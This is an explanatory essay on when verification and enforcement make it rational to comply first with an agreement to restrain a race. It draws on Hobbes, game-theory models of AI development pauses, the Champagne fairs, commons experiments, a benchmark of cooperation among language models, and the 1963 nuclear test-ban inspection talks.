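# How verification and enforcement can make it safe to comply first

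## Why complying first is risky, and what verification and enforcement change

In the fourteenth chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), *Of the First and Second Natural Laws, and of Contracts*, the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued that keeping an agreement first is risky because "he that performeth first, has no assurance the other will perform after". Where no authority stands over both parties, he wrote, any reasonable suspicion makes their agreement void, because words are too weak to restrain ambition, avarice and anger. Whoever performs first then only betrays himself to his enemy. Hobbes held that once a common power has enough force to compel both sides, the fear that the other party won't perform is no longer reasonable, and whoever is due to perform first must do so.

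Arms treaties, fishing limits and proposals to slow the development of artificial intelligence (AI) all ask for restraint, which means that a party does less than it could. An early complier, a party that keeps an agreement before it knows whether the others will, gives something up at once and benefits only if the others follow. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower development so that safety research could catch up, and the heads of several rival companies voiced support. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) observe in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that each firm may still reason that if it slows down, a rival will press ahead.

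Hobbes's remedy was a sovereign, but states have none above them, so they have to get assurance from monitoring, verification and enforcement. Monitoring means collecting information about what a party does. Verification means using that information to judge whether the party is keeping the agreement. Enforcement is the agreed or expected response to a violation, including steps that protect the honest party. A trusted third party, which is a body that isn't party to the agreement, may do some of this work for them. How far these measures make early compliance rational depends on what each party stands to gain and lose, which game theory can represent compactly.

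### Two games

Suppose that two rivals each choose between restraint and racing, without knowing the other's choice. Four payoffs matter to each of them:

- R, when both restrain
- S, when it restrains alone and the other races
- T, when it races alone and the other restrains
- P, when both race

The letters are standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) glosses them as reward, sucker, temptation and punishment.

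In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does best by racing while the other restrains (T), next best if both restrain (R), worse if both race (P), and worst by restraining while the other races (S). Racing is better whatever the other party does, since T > R and P > S. Two sensible parties therefore both race and get P, though each would have preferred R.

An assurance game swaps the top two payoffs, so that R > T > P > S. It is also called the stag hunt, after a story by Rousseau that *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) applies to relations between states. A group of hunters can trap a stag if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to chase a rabbit. Every hunter prefers the stag, but the hunt may still fail because a hunter who doubts the others does better to leave than to wait alone, and if he voices his doubts, he gives the others a reason to leave too.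 Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable outcomes in this game because no party gains by changing course on its own.

Writers on AI disagree about which game describes a race between states. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats it as a prisoner's dilemma. In its model, a state's security equals its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so a state that pauses alone always loses. The formula omits disasters that would harm both states, on the ground that defeat by a rival is an immediate danger, while loss of control over AI is a prospective one. Katzke and Futerman (2024) focus on the shared danger in *The Manhattan Trap*. They argue that if superintelligent AI would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, a race to build it invites pre-emptive war and could produce an uncontrolled system more powerful than any army. Each state should then prefer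 restraint if the other does too. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) ranks the payoffs in the same order.

Even on this more hopeful account, a little suspicion that a rival will build superintelligence can lead a state to build it too. Katzke and Futerman imagine a United States that sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligent system and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if America holds back. A government that considers subjection to China as bad as extinction would build the system.

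Fudenberg and Koh get both answers from one model. Two firms choose how fast to develop while safety research advances at a fixed rate, and once capabilities get ahead of safety, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. At low risk, racing is the only equilibrium, meaning a set of choices that no party would want to change alone. At high risk, pacing is the only equilibrium. In between, either can happen, and the firms face something close to a stag hunt. So which game they are playing depends on how dangerous the race is, and in practice on how dangerous they believe it is. Designing for the prisoner's dilemma is safer, since an arrangement that works there will also work for parties who fear the race more.

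*The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* argues that the two games are usually inadequate models of why states fail to cooperate. A single simultaneous choice does leave out a lot. Jervis notes, for example, that even a prisoner's dilemma starts to resemble a stag hunt when the same parties meet repeatedly without a known end. The single-choice version is still useful for tracing which payoff a given safeguard changes.

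### The condition for complying first

Let p be the probability, in one party's estimate, that the other will comply. Complying is then worth pR + (1 − p)S and racing is worth pT + (1 − p)P. The party should comply when

pR + (1 − p)S ≥ pT + (1 − p)P

which rearranges to

p(R − T) ≥ (1 − p)(P − S).

The left side is the gain from complying when the partner also complies, multiplied by the probability that the partner does. The right side is the loss from complying when the partner does not, multiplied by the probability of that outcome.

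With the invented payoffs R = 4, S = 0, T = 5 and P = 2, which are ordered as in a prisoner's dilemma, the condition becomes 4p ≥ 5p + 2(1 − p), or p ≥ 2. No probability can satisfy this. Even a party certain that its rival would comply would defect to get 5 instead of 4. Summits and friendly statements would not change this, because lack of trust is not what stops the two parties from complying.

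Monitoring that catches a lone violator with probability 0.8, combined with a penalty that lowers the violator's payoff by 2.5, reduces the expected payoff from racing alone to 5 − (0.8 × 2.5) = 3. From highest to lowest, the payoffs are now 4, 3, 2 and 0, which makes this an assurance game. Complying is at least as good as racing whenever p is at least 2/3. *Assuring* (2010) claims more generally that, in the real world, all the standard solutions to prisoner's dilemmas lead to assurance games.

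The penalty removes the temptation to race but not the fear that the rival will race. An early complier whose rival races still ends up with nothing, whatever happens to the rival afterwards. Each side therefore needs to be at least two-thirds confident that the other will comply, which is a lot to ask of adversaries. A harsher penalty would lower that threshold, but even one large enough to cut T to 0 would leave it at one-third.

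Protecting the honest party also makes it safer to comply first, because it raises S, the honest party's payoff when the other side cheats. Suppose that monitors, with the same detection probability of 0.8, find the violation early enough for the honest party to resume racing and get 1.5 instead of 0. S then rises to 1.2, and the threshold falls to about 0.44. Detection is timely if it lets the honest party avoid most of the loss. A violation discovered years later may still bring a penalty, which can lower T, but the discovery comes too late to raise S. Fudenberg and Koh reach a related result for firms that hide their newest systems until release. The longer it takes rivals to see a new capability, the bigger the lead a cheating firm can build, and the harder pacing is to sustain.

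Jervis thought that the fear of being exploited drives rivalry between states more strongly than anything else. A state that can survive being cheated for a while has no need to cheat in anticipation. It can wait to see what the other state does, in effect moving second instead of simultaneously. His example is the American argument over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, which in the terms used here was a disagreement about S. Opponents of the programme believed that the country's margin of safety would outlast a Soviet lead, while its advocates thought that catastrophe would be all but certain if the Soviets got the bomb first.

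A response protects the honest party only if that party would really carry it out. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in AI development between a leading country and a follower, with no fines. If monitors find a secret advance in time, the honest country restarts, and both end up in the race they would have had without an agreement. In the running example, if the restart recovers the full payoff of 2, then T = 2.6 and S = 1.6. This reduces both the temptation and the fear, and the threshold drops to about 0.22.

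But the honest country must prefer restarting to continuing to wait. In Gan's main example, it does. With much grimmer inputs, where a race carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe, the leader would rather keep waiting and be overtaken than race. Its threat to restart is then not credible, and no amount of monitoring deters the follower. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research during the pause have made a race more survivable. I would not rely on the exact figure, but this is a real problem for anyone who hopes that fear of catastrophe alone will hold an agreement together.

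Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, argues that cooperation depends partly on being able to tell whether another party is cooperating or defecting, and verification provides this ability. A party's behaviour can also help show whether it is trustworthy. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, shows that trustworthy parties can reassure each other with costly signals, provided that they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. Complying first is such a signal. Good safeguards therefore make early compliance less risky but also less convincing, because they reduce the risk for a party with bad intentions as well.

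### False alarms

Monitoring also produces false alarms, which are findings of violation against a party that complied. These lower R, the payoff the whole arrangement depends on. If a complying party faces a false alarm with probability f, and the penalty is still 2.5, then R falls to 4 − 2.5f.

| False alarm rate | R | Confidence needed, penalty only | Confidence needed, penalty and timely response |
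|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| 0.1 | 3.75 | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| 0.2 | 3.50 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| 0.3 | 3.25 | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| 0.4 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When the false-accusation rate is 0.4, a party breaks even by complying only if it is certain the other will comply. Above that rate, the game is a prisoner's dilemma again. The deterrent is the penalty multiplied by the difference between the chance of catching a cheat and the chance of accusing an innocent party. Here that product must be at least 1, the difference between the original T and R. If the two chances are equal, no penalty makes compliance the better choice.

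The table understates the harm from false alarms because it counts only the penalty. If the other side believes the false finding and restarts its programme, the innocent party gets 2 from the race and loses 2.5 to the penalty, for a total of −0.5 instead of the 4 it expected. Each increase of 0.1 in the false alarm rate then lowers R by 0.45 instead of 0.25. Waiting for confirmation would reduce such errors, but it would leave less time to act on what was detected. An agreement has to settle in advance how much evidence justifies which response. Gan assumes that every finding is truthful, so Gan's results are a best case in this respect.

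A party that expects to be punished whether or not it complies has little reason to comply. In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro argue that a threat works only if it comes with a credible assurance that the target will not be punished if it complies.

### Joining and staying

The discussion so far has assumed that the two parties have already signed. A voluntary agreement must first meet the participation condition, which requires that joining be worth more to a party than staying outside. Once a party has joined, the compliance condition requires that keeping the rules be worth more to it than breaking them.

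In the running example, staying outside means a race worth 2. Joining an agreement that both sides keep is worth 4, less 0.25 for a false alarm rate of 0.1, less the burden of being monitored. If that burden exceeds 1.75, neither party should sign. It includes inspectors' salaries, idle machines, and exposure, since the access that proves compliance can reveal secrets that harm the inspected party. Members bear this burden whether or not they cheat, so it does not affect the compliance condition. Whether parties would join an agreement is therefore a separate question from whether they would keep it. Rivals will sign a treaty without inspections and then break it, and they may refuse a treaty with very thorough inspections that they would have kept.

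Gan shows that the two conditions diverge over time. In this report's notation, Gan's illustrative payoffs are R = 2.5, T = 3.2, P = 1.0 and S = 0.6. Monitoring produces findings at some average monthly rate and reduces each country's payoff by 27 times that rate. At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch up in secret. To make cheating unattractive, monitors need a rate of about 0.032 findings a month, which gives them a 32 percent chance of catching the follower in time. Each country would accept a rate of up to 0.056, so a deal is possible.

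Computing power keeps growing during the pause, however, so a secret programme could catch up faster. By month 24 the follower would need only 5.74 months. Deterrence then takes a rate of 0.067, and after paying for it each country keeps about 0.70, less than the 1.0 it would get from racing. Neither country would therefore agree to buy monitoring at that date, even though it could still deter cheating. In this example, a deal is no longer possible after month 18.9. That date is not a forecast, because Gan chose the payoffs rather than estimating them.

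A 32 percent chance of detection is enough to make cheating unprofitable on average, but a country that cheated anyway would go undetected about two times in three. Governments that want near-certain warning therefore need far more monitoring than deterrence requires. Mutual racing also remains an equilibrium even when both conditions hold, so a well-designed agreement makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

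*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) is more optimistic about both conditions. It calculates that a perceived 10 percent chance of catastrophe could be enough for both sides to join and keep the agreement. This assumes that each side values winning the AI race about one and a half times as much as the existing balance of power, and that defecting first gives it at most a 75 percent chance of winning. Because the calculation uses perceived risk, leaders who put the danger at 1 percent face different payoffs, whatever the true figure is.

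### What the third party must be trusted with

Hobbes gave every job to one sovereign, but the parties to an agreement can divide the jobs among several bodies. Each job requires a different kind of trust.

| Job | What it does | What the parties must trust it to do |
|---|---|---|
| Observer | Collects information and reports it | See accurately, report quickly, keep unrelated secrets |
| Judge | Decides whether the information amounts to a violation | Apply the agreed standard to friend and rival alike |
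| Holder of deposits | Keeps assets that the parties hand over in advance | Keep them safe and release them only under the agreed rules |
| Guarantor | Protects or compensates the honest party, or acts against the violator | Have the means and the will to act, and not use them for its own ends |

The judge addresses Hobbes's complaint that without a common power, everyone judges his own fears. Hobbes did hold that a party is not released from a promise by a worry it already had when it made the promise. Only a new fact or a new sign of bad faith can release it. But someone still has to decide what counts as a new fact, and if each side decides for itself, a nervous party will behave the same way as a dishonest one.

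Deposits can do more than fines. In the running example, suppose each party hands over 2.5 at the start, and a lone violator's deposit goes to the party it cheated. T stays at 3, but S rises to 0.8 × 2.5 = 2, exactly what the honest party would have got from racing. The right-hand side of the condition is now zero, so complying first is rational at any level of confidence. But deposits also give each side a reason to make false accusations, because a party whose innocent rival loses its deposit gets 4 plus 2.5, more than it could have made by cheating. The judge therefore needs to be correspondingly better. Deposits also work only for losses that money can make good, such as a firm's lost sales, and not for a state's loss of independence.

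A guarantor can change behaviour without acting. Jervis describes a proposal to guarantee white residents of Rhodesia fair payment for their property if they left the country. He argued that the guarantee would make them more likely to stay, because the danger was in being among the last to leave, and the guarantee would make that bearable.

### What "without coercion" means

An arrangement with penalties can still be voluntary, in the sense that the parties consent beforehand, including to penalties they may later face, and nobody punishes them for staying out. They have a reason to consent because, as Jervis notes, each party to a prisoner's dilemma would give up its own power to defect if the others lost theirs. In the example, each side accepts exposure to a fine of 2.5 because the same fine restrains its rival, and mutual restraint is worth 4 to it, compared with 2 for the race. *Assuring*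 describes this as collectively hiring someone to change the payoffs. Scholars of taxation and of shared resources use the term quasi-voluntary compliance for compliance that is chosen but backed by penalties.

A critic will answer that this only moves the coercion elsewhere. The violator does not want the penalty when it arrives, even after agreeing to it years before. As Hobbes observed, armed men lead criminals to prison even though the criminals have consented to the law that condemns them. The signature may be suspect too. Hobbes held that promises made out of fear are binding in the state of nature, including a prisoner's promise of ransom and a weak prince's acceptance of a bad peace. By that standard almost any treaty is voluntary. Suppose that a powerful state threatens its rival until staying outside an agreement is worth 0.5 to the rival instead of 2. The rival will then sign an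 agreement worth 1, which formally satisfies the participation condition but leaves the rival worse off than if nobody had proposed anything.

The first half of the objection is right that enforcement against an unwilling violator is coercion, and prior consent does not change what it feels like. Consent does establish who authorised the penalty, which acts it covers and what its limit is, and it binds the party demanding enforcement to the same rule. The second half calls for a stricter participation condition: the agreement must leave each party better off than it would have been if no one had threatened it into signing. An agreement that fails this test is coercive even if every party signed it.

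The reply is most convincing when the parties are roughly equal and each could refuse to join. It is weaker for a small state or a young company whose only alternative to joining is to let larger rivals write the rules. It also weakens over time because, as Jervis points out, leaders cannot bind their successors, and a government may face penalties that only its predecessor accepted. A right to withdraw after notice partly solves this problem. If the notice period is long enough, it also gives the remaining parties time to protect themselves before the departing one can gain an advantage.

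## Merchant judges and commons experiments

A merchant who hands over goods on credit has complied first, and if the buyer goes home without paying, the local court may be unable to reach the buyer. Traders took this risk constantly at the Champagne fairs of the twelfth and thirteenth centuries, a yearly cycle of six markets where Flemish and French merchants exchanged cloth and wool for spices and luxuries from the south. *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) presents a model inspired by the fairs, in which a judge makes honest dealing rational even though he can't seize goods or jail anyone.

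### A judge without force

The model treats each sale as a prisoner's dilemma. Two honest traders earn 1 each (R = 1), and two cheats earn nothing (P = 0). A trader who cheats an honest partner earns more than 1 (T > 1), while the partner makes a loss (S < 0).

Two traders who meet repeatedly can each punish the other's cheating at their next deal. Milgrom and colleagues show that this also works in a large community where the same pair rarely meets twice, provided that everyone knows how everyone else has behaved. A cheat's next partner can then punish him for cheating the last one. If traders lack that knowledge and never meet the same partner again, cheating at every opportunity is the only equilibrium.

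The judge supplies the missing knowledge. Each trade now has six steps:

1. Each trader may pay Q to ask the judge whether the partner has an unpaid judgment on record. Both traders learn the answer, and each learns whether the other asked.
2. They trade, honestly or not.
3. Either may appeal to the judge at a cost of C, but only after paying for a query in step 1.
4. If the one who appeals was honest and the partner cheated, the judge awards damages of J.
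5. The cheat chooses whether to pay.
6. If he refuses, the judge records the unpaid judgment.

Anyone who later queries the cheat's record will refuse to deal with him, and this boycott is the only sanction.

Honesty is an equilibrium if each step is worthwhile for the person who has to take it. Let F be what it costs the cheat to deliver damages of J. F may be well above J if his wealth is in land or far away. Let δ be the value today of one unit of profit from the next trade, so that δ is close to 1 when trade is frequent. The conditions are then

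T − 1 ≤ F ≤ (1 − Q)δ/(1 − δ), and J ≥ C.

The first inequality requires that paying damages cost the cheat at least as much as he gained by cheating. The second requires that paying cost him no more than the future trade he would lose by refusing, which is worth 1 − Q per deal. A judge therefore can't deter cheating just by raising the damages. If paying costs more than the lost trade, the cheat will prefer to abandon the market, and victims who expect this won't appeal. J must also cover the cost of an appeal, or the judge will never hear of the offence.

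In the model, a trader can appeal only if he first queried his partner's record. Without this rule, traders might not pay for queries, because checking a partner's record mostly benefits other people, by making cheating unprofitable. Under the rule, a trader who skips the query has no recourse, and his partner knows this and cheats him. Everyone therefore pays for the record to protect himself.

In the most demanding example that Milgrom and colleagues give, a cheat earns 7, a query costs one-third, an appeal costs 3, δ is 0.9, and half of any wealth transferred is lost. A judgment that costs the cheat 6 therefore delivers 3 to the victim. The 6 cancels the cheat's extra gain over honest trade, the 3 covers the appeal, and the future trade at stake is worth (2/3) × 9 = 6, so all the conditions just hold. Since nobody cheats in equilibrium, nobody appeals or pays damages, and the only running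 cost is the query.

The award in this example covers the victim's cost of appealing but not the original loss from being cheated. For an early complier, then, the judge helps mainly by lowering T. He raises S only in the sense that he warns traders away from known offenders. A trader's only protection against a first-time cheat is the cheat's wish to stay in business, which a merchant about to retire doesn't have. The model also leaves out merchants who cheat in one town and move to another where nobody has their record, an omission Milgrom and colleagues count as a weakness.

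### What happens if the judge takes bribes

Suppose that the judge threatens to report an unpaid judgment that doesn't exist unless the trader pays him. Milgrom and colleagues find an equilibrium in which traders refuse. Anyone who pays once expects the judge to come back before every later deal and take all the profit, so paying amounts to giving up future trade. Someone who refuses misses a single deal, and the judge loses his fee. Since the threat earns the judge nothing, he doesn't make it. This works if

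T ≤ 1 + (1 − Q)(2δ − 1)/(1 − δ),

which is stricter than the condition for honesty under an honest judge. The demanding example fails it, because the right-hand side comes to 6.33 and T is 7. A trader there would pay any bribe below about 0.67, cheat his current partner and leave the market for good. If δ rose from 0.9 to 0.91, he would refuse.

A judge who conceals real offences is harder to deter than one who invents them. A trader with an unpaid judgment can cheat again if the judge keeps quiet, and the two can share the proceeds. A trader who is falsely reported knows that the judge is lying, but one who is misled by the judge's silence finds out only after the trade. Milgrom and colleagues thought concealment was the hardest kind of corruption to prevent, and they did not solve it.

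### Who enforced contracts at the fairs

Historical evidence contradicts the model's picture of the fairs. In *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?*, Edwards and Ogilvie (2011) found no private judges there. The fair-wardens, whom earlier writers had taken for private judges, were officials of the count of Champagne and later of the French king. By the 1260s they could confiscate goods, impose fines and imprison people. Merchants could also choose the count's ordinary courts, town courts or church tribunals. These courts competed for cases, which gave them a reason to be impartial. In *The Medieval Law Merchant*, Kadens goes further and calls the story of a separate medieval merchant law a myth.

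The fairs therefore don't prove that long-distance trade flourished without public enforcement. But the disagreement is narrower than it looks, because Milgrom and colleagues accepted that a local lord could appoint the judges and that a merchant caught cheating at a fair would go to jail. They were trying to explain how a cheating merchant could be held to account after he had left, which was a problem for the real wardens too.

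From about 1260, the wardens pursued such debtors by writing to the authorities where they were. After at least three letters, the wardens could threaten to ban all merchants under that jurisdiction from the fairs. In 1299–1300 they asked the mayor of London to arrest a Florentine over a debt of 1,600 livres. The mayor declined because he had concluded that the man owed nothing. The wardens then threatened London's merchants instead of Florence's, because London's courts had refused to act. The threat was slow and unreliable. London delayed for seven years, and Florence once replied that it was too busy to deal with an unpaid debt.

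Edwards and Ogilvie found no evidence that the wardens used these bans to enforce merchants' contracts before 1260, although by then the fairs had dominated European trade for about eighty years. They suggest that merchants paid because a defaulter could escape the courts only by staying away permanently, and the fairs were too profitable to give up. The model places the same upper limit on F, though its judge has no coercive power and these courts did. Parties beyond the reach of force will therefore still pay no more than they would lose by being excluded, but the claim that exclusion was enough without public courts doesn't hold.

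The fairs also faced a danger the model leaves out, a guarantor who turns on the people he protects. The counts had treated all merchants alike, partly because the fairs made them rich. The French crown, which took over Champagne in 1285, had other priorities. In January 1297, during a conflict with Flanders, royal officials arrested the Flemish merchants at the Lagny fair and sold their goods. Tax revenue from the other five fairs fell from 8,383 livres in 1296 to 3,320 in 1298–9. Edwards and Ogilvie blame royal policy, including the crown's repeated extortion of Italian merchants, for the initial collapse, and wider European warfare for making it permanent.

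### Promises and fines in the laboratory

A trade has two parties, whereas a fishery may have hundreds of users. Fisheries, forests, grazing land and irrigation systems are common-pool resources: it is hard to keep people out, and whatever one person takes is unavailable to the others. In *Covenants with and without a Sword*, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) tested whether users of such a resource can hold each other to an agreement without an outside authority. The title is a reply to Hobbes, who wrote that covenants without the sword are only words.

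Participants in these experiments divided tokens between two markets. One paid a fixed private return. The other represented the shared resource, and every token invested there lowered the average return for everybody. The researchers scored each group by the share of the maximum surplus it captured.

A made-up example shows why groups overuse such a resource. Suppose that nine people share a fishery, and each day of fishing earns 10 − 0.1X more than a day of other work, where X is the total number of days the group fishes. The group's surplus over other work peaks at 250, when it fishes 50 days in total. But each fisher bears only part of the harm that his extra days cause, so in equilibrium each fishes 10 days. The total is then 90 days, and the surplus is only 90, or 36 percent of the maximum. If one fisher alone cuts back to 5 days, his own surplus falls from 10 to 7.5, while each other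 fisher's rises from 10 to 15.

Ostrom and colleagues compared groups that could only talk, either once or repeatedly, with groups that could only fine each other and groups that could talk once and then fine each other. Players had to pay a fee to fine someone. Groups that could neither talk nor fine captured a small share of the possible surplus. One discussion raised that share considerably, and repeated discussion raised it further, even though the players' agreements were not binding.

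Fines that the experimenters introduced without discussion did little good, because the fees and fines used up the gains. Groups that talked first and then chose to adopt fines did best, coming close to the maximum and seldom having to fine anyone. Groups that had the same choice but turned fines down broke their agreements much more often.

Hobbes was wrong that words alone cannot hold people to an agreement, at least for people who could talk face to face about small sums of money. The results also count against imposing penalties without a shared understanding of what they are for. However, groups that chose to adopt fines may have been more cooperative to begin with, which could explain some of their success compared with groups whose fines were imposed.

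### Quasi-voluntary compliance in long-lived commons

The political scientist Margaret Levi developed the idea of quasi-voluntary compliance to explain why most people pay taxes without an official coming to collect. She argues that taxpayers keep paying as long as they believe the government will keep its side of the bargain and other people are paying too. The penalty for evasion therefore matters even to people who never consider cheating, because it gives them reason to believe others are paying.

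Elinor Ostrom applied this idea to shared resources in her book *Governing the Commons* (1990). She described users as making a contingent commitment, in which each promises to follow the rules as long as most of the others do. Someone who complies early may lose out if the others break their promises, but he can stop complying once he finds out. He therefore needs a quick and easy way to check whether the others are following the rules.

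Users of long-lived commons often do their own monitoring and enforcement. The 1991 version of the experimental paper, *Covenants With and Without a Sword*, notes that fishers, irrigators and herders have repeatedly organised themselves, watched each other and punished those who broke their commitments. Where farmers take turns with irrigation water, the next in line has a strong reason to arrive at the gate on time, because he loses water at once if his neighbour runs over. This monitoring takes almost no extra effort because it is a by-product of farming. It also catches violations promptly, because the person who detects them is the one they harm.

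Ostrom found that enduring commons tend to use graduated sanctions, which start small and rise with the seriousness and frequency of the offence. A small first fine shows the offender that someone noticed and shows everyone else that the rules are still enforced. It also keeps a person who broke a rule in an emergency from leaving the group, and it reduces the harm from a false alarm. In the previous section's example, with a penalty of 2.5 and a false alarm rate of 0.1, a complying party loses an average of 0.25. With a first fine of 0.5, it would lose only 0.05.

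The same arithmetic shows where graduated sanctions fail. With a detection rate of 0.8, a fine of 0.5 makes the expected penalty for cheating only 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.1) = 0.35 higher than for complying, which is less than the gain of 1 from cheating in that example. Farmers can tolerate this because one stolen hour of water isn't decisive, and the thief will be fined more for the next offence. But a party that could win everything with one violation will never face the heavier penalties for repeat offences.

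Many groups overused their resources without ever agreeing on rules, so long-lived commons show what successful users did, but not how often the same rules would succeed elsewhere.

### Four mechanisms among software agents

It is hard to compare fairs, fisheries and tax systems because the people, the stakes and the rules all differ at once. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, kept the players and the games fixed and changed only the rules. Their players were six large language models, which they matched against each other in every combination. The comparison used four games:

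- **Prisoner's dilemma.** Mutual cooperation pays 2 each and mutual defection 1 each. A lone defector gets 3 and leaves the other player with 0.
- **Public goods.** Three players each decide whether to contribute 1 unit, which returns half a unit to each of the three.
- **Trust game.** If one player invests and the other shares the returns, both get 10. If the second player keeps everything, the split is 0 and 20.
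- **Traveller's dilemma.** Each player names a price from $2 to $5. If the prices differ, both players receive the lower one, adjusted by a $2 transfer from the higher bidder to the lower. Each has a reason to undercut the other until both name $2.

Without any added mechanism, recent models defected consistently. The researchers then tried repetition, reputation, mediation and contracts. They proved that under each mechanism, rational players can sustain any outcome that all of them prefer to an equilibrium of the original game. Theory therefore gave no reason to expect one mechanism to work better than another. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde reports average scores on a scale from 0 (universal defection) to 1 (full cooperation).

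| Mechanism | What the players can do | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | Play once | 0.072 |
| Reputation, longer history | See a new partner's past play, that of the partner's former partners, and so on | 0.227 |
| Reputation, shorter history | See a new partner's own recent play | 0.321 |
| Repetition | Play the same partner again and remember past moves | 0.587 |
| Mediation | Let a third party choose their move under a published plan | 0.695 |
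| Contracts | Agree on payments that depend on what each player does | 0.801 |

The two best performers, mediation and contracts, both address the risk of complying first. A mediator can cooperate on the players' behalf if both delegate to it, and defect if only one does. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who delegates alone then gets 1, the same as from mutual defection, instead of 0. Delegating is therefore a conditional commitment to cooperate, which the mediator carries out. A contract can require a lone defector to pay the cooperator 2, which changes their payoffs from 3 and 0 to 1 and 2. Each player then does better by cooperating, whatever the other does.

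Reputation did worst, and the longer history did worse than the shorter one. The models' written reasoning expressed uncertainty about other players' intentions far more often under reputation than under any other mechanism. One possible reason is that the models had to interpret raw histories themselves, with no agreed way to tell an unprovoked defection from a justified punishment. The merchant judge, by contrast, hears both sides, decides who cheated and reports only whether a judgment remains unpaid. Tewolde and colleagues did not test a record like the judge's, so this explanation is a guess, but Tewolde also suspects that the lack of a shared norm for reading the histories hurt the result. He cautions that the ranking applies to the particular versions they tried.

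The researchers also simulated a population in which models that earned more became more common. Without a mechanism, the one model that sometimes cooperated, GPT-4o, died out, and the score fell to 0.021. With repetition, mediation or contracts, the score rose above 0.99. Under these mechanisms, selection for higher earnings favoured cooperation, so cooperation in the simulations did not depend on goodwill.

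CoopEval tests software agents, not companies or states. The agents have no voters or shareholders, and they lose only points if someone cheats them. No one can break the rules, because the program reports every past move correctly, collects every payment a contract requires, and runs a mediator that can't take bribes. A company or a state can hide what it has done or refuse to pay, and it may never agree to let a third party act in its place.

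## Inspections in American and Soviet arms control

In early 1963 the Soviet Union was willing to let foreign inspectors in two or three times a year to check that it wasn't testing nuclear weapons underground. The United States, which had once asked for 20 visits, now wanted seven. Both governments were eager for a test ban after the Cuban missile crisis, but they never agreed on a number. According to the National Academies' *Nuclear Test Bans*, some participants thought five was the obvious compromise, but neither President Kennedy nor the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev felt politically secure enough to propose it.

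Inspectors mattered because an underground explosion shakes the ground much as an earthquake does. In 1958 scientists from both blocs concluded that about 170 monitoring stations and ten ships, backed by inspections, could identify even small explosions. American researchers soon cast doubt on this by calculating that a test in a huge cavern might send out a seismic signal a hundred times weaker than usual. Instruments would therefore record some events that nobody could identify without visiting the site.

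Khrushchev regarded more than three visits a year as spying, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, a digest of the American records. A misunderstanding worsened the dispute. Soviet officials left two informal talks, held without an interpreter, believing that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had offered two to four inspections. Dean insisted that he had said eight to ten. In July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew his offer and told the American envoy Averell Harriman that he would accept no inspections. He still agreed to automatic seismic stations, known as black boxes, according to the State Department's *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16*. Kimball and Boese report in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* (2003) that he compared American assurances to a cat's promise to eat the mice and leave the bacon.

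Even agreement on five inspections might not have led to a treaty, because Moscow had offered three black boxes while Washington wanted eight to ten, and the two sides had not settled what inspectors could do once they arrived. The negotiators left underground tests, which continued for three more decades, out of the agreement. Within ten days they had a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each country could detect explosions with its own instruments.

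Both sides had already seen how restraint could hurt a country if the other side abandoned it. Neither had tested since late 1958, although by 1961 no formal moratorium bound them. On 30 August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and it then set off 30 atmospheric explosions within 60 days. The United States detected the violation of the informal truce at once and carried out small underground tests within two weeks, but it was not ready for a full atmospheric series until the following spring. When the Joint Chiefs of Staff endorsed the 1963 treaty, one of their conditions was that the country stay ready to resume atmospheric testing quickly. That readiness raised S, the first section's notation for the payoff to a party whose partner cheats.

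### When inspection is itself a threat

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, model a state that might arm secretly and another that tries to detect it. In a "closed deal" the arming state admits no inspectors, so the monitor relies on spies, satellites and intercepted messages. Their Proposition 2 holds that such a deal is possible if and only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]G ≥ δλ(W − V) − k.

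The terms are as follows (Coe and Vaynman write S for G, but S already has another meaning here):

- δ is the value today of one unit of benefit in the next period.
- λ is the chance that one period of secret effort produces the new weapons.
- τ is the chance that the monitor detects an effort that has not yet succeeded.
- G is what the two states together gain from the deal, compared with what they would get if it collapsed.
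- W is what the arming state would get from a conflict once it had the new weapons.
- V is what it gets if the monitor catches and punishes it.
- k is the cost of the effort.

The right side is the temptation to cheat. The left side is the largest reward the monitor can offer for compliance, multiplied by the chance that cheating forfeits it. A cheater loses the reward if the monitor detects the effort to arm, and also if that effort succeeds, because the model assumes that everyone can then see the weapons.

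An invented example shows how demanding this is. If δ is 0.9, the disputed benefits are worth 10 over time. Suppose the states fall into a conflict without a deal, and this conflict is worth 6 to the monitor and 3 to the arming state, so G = 1. New weapons would raise the arming state's payoff from conflict to 7, and each effort to build them lowers its payoff by 0.1 and has a 0.2 chance of success. The temptation is then 0.9 × 0.2 × (7 − 3) − 0.1 = 0.62, and the deal holds if the monitor detects at least 61 percent of efforts. If the chance of success rises to 0.25, the monitor must detect at least 85 percent.

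Satellites and spies may not provide enough information to support a deal, in which case the state that might arm can admit inspectors. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspectors learned only whether the state was arming, some level of inspection would always support a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat. With near-perfect monitoring, the other state would learn of cheating at once and be no worse off than if it had never signed. The argument holds only if that state can still respond as fast as it could have without a deal. The American delay in 1961 and 1962 shows that a state may respond more slowly.

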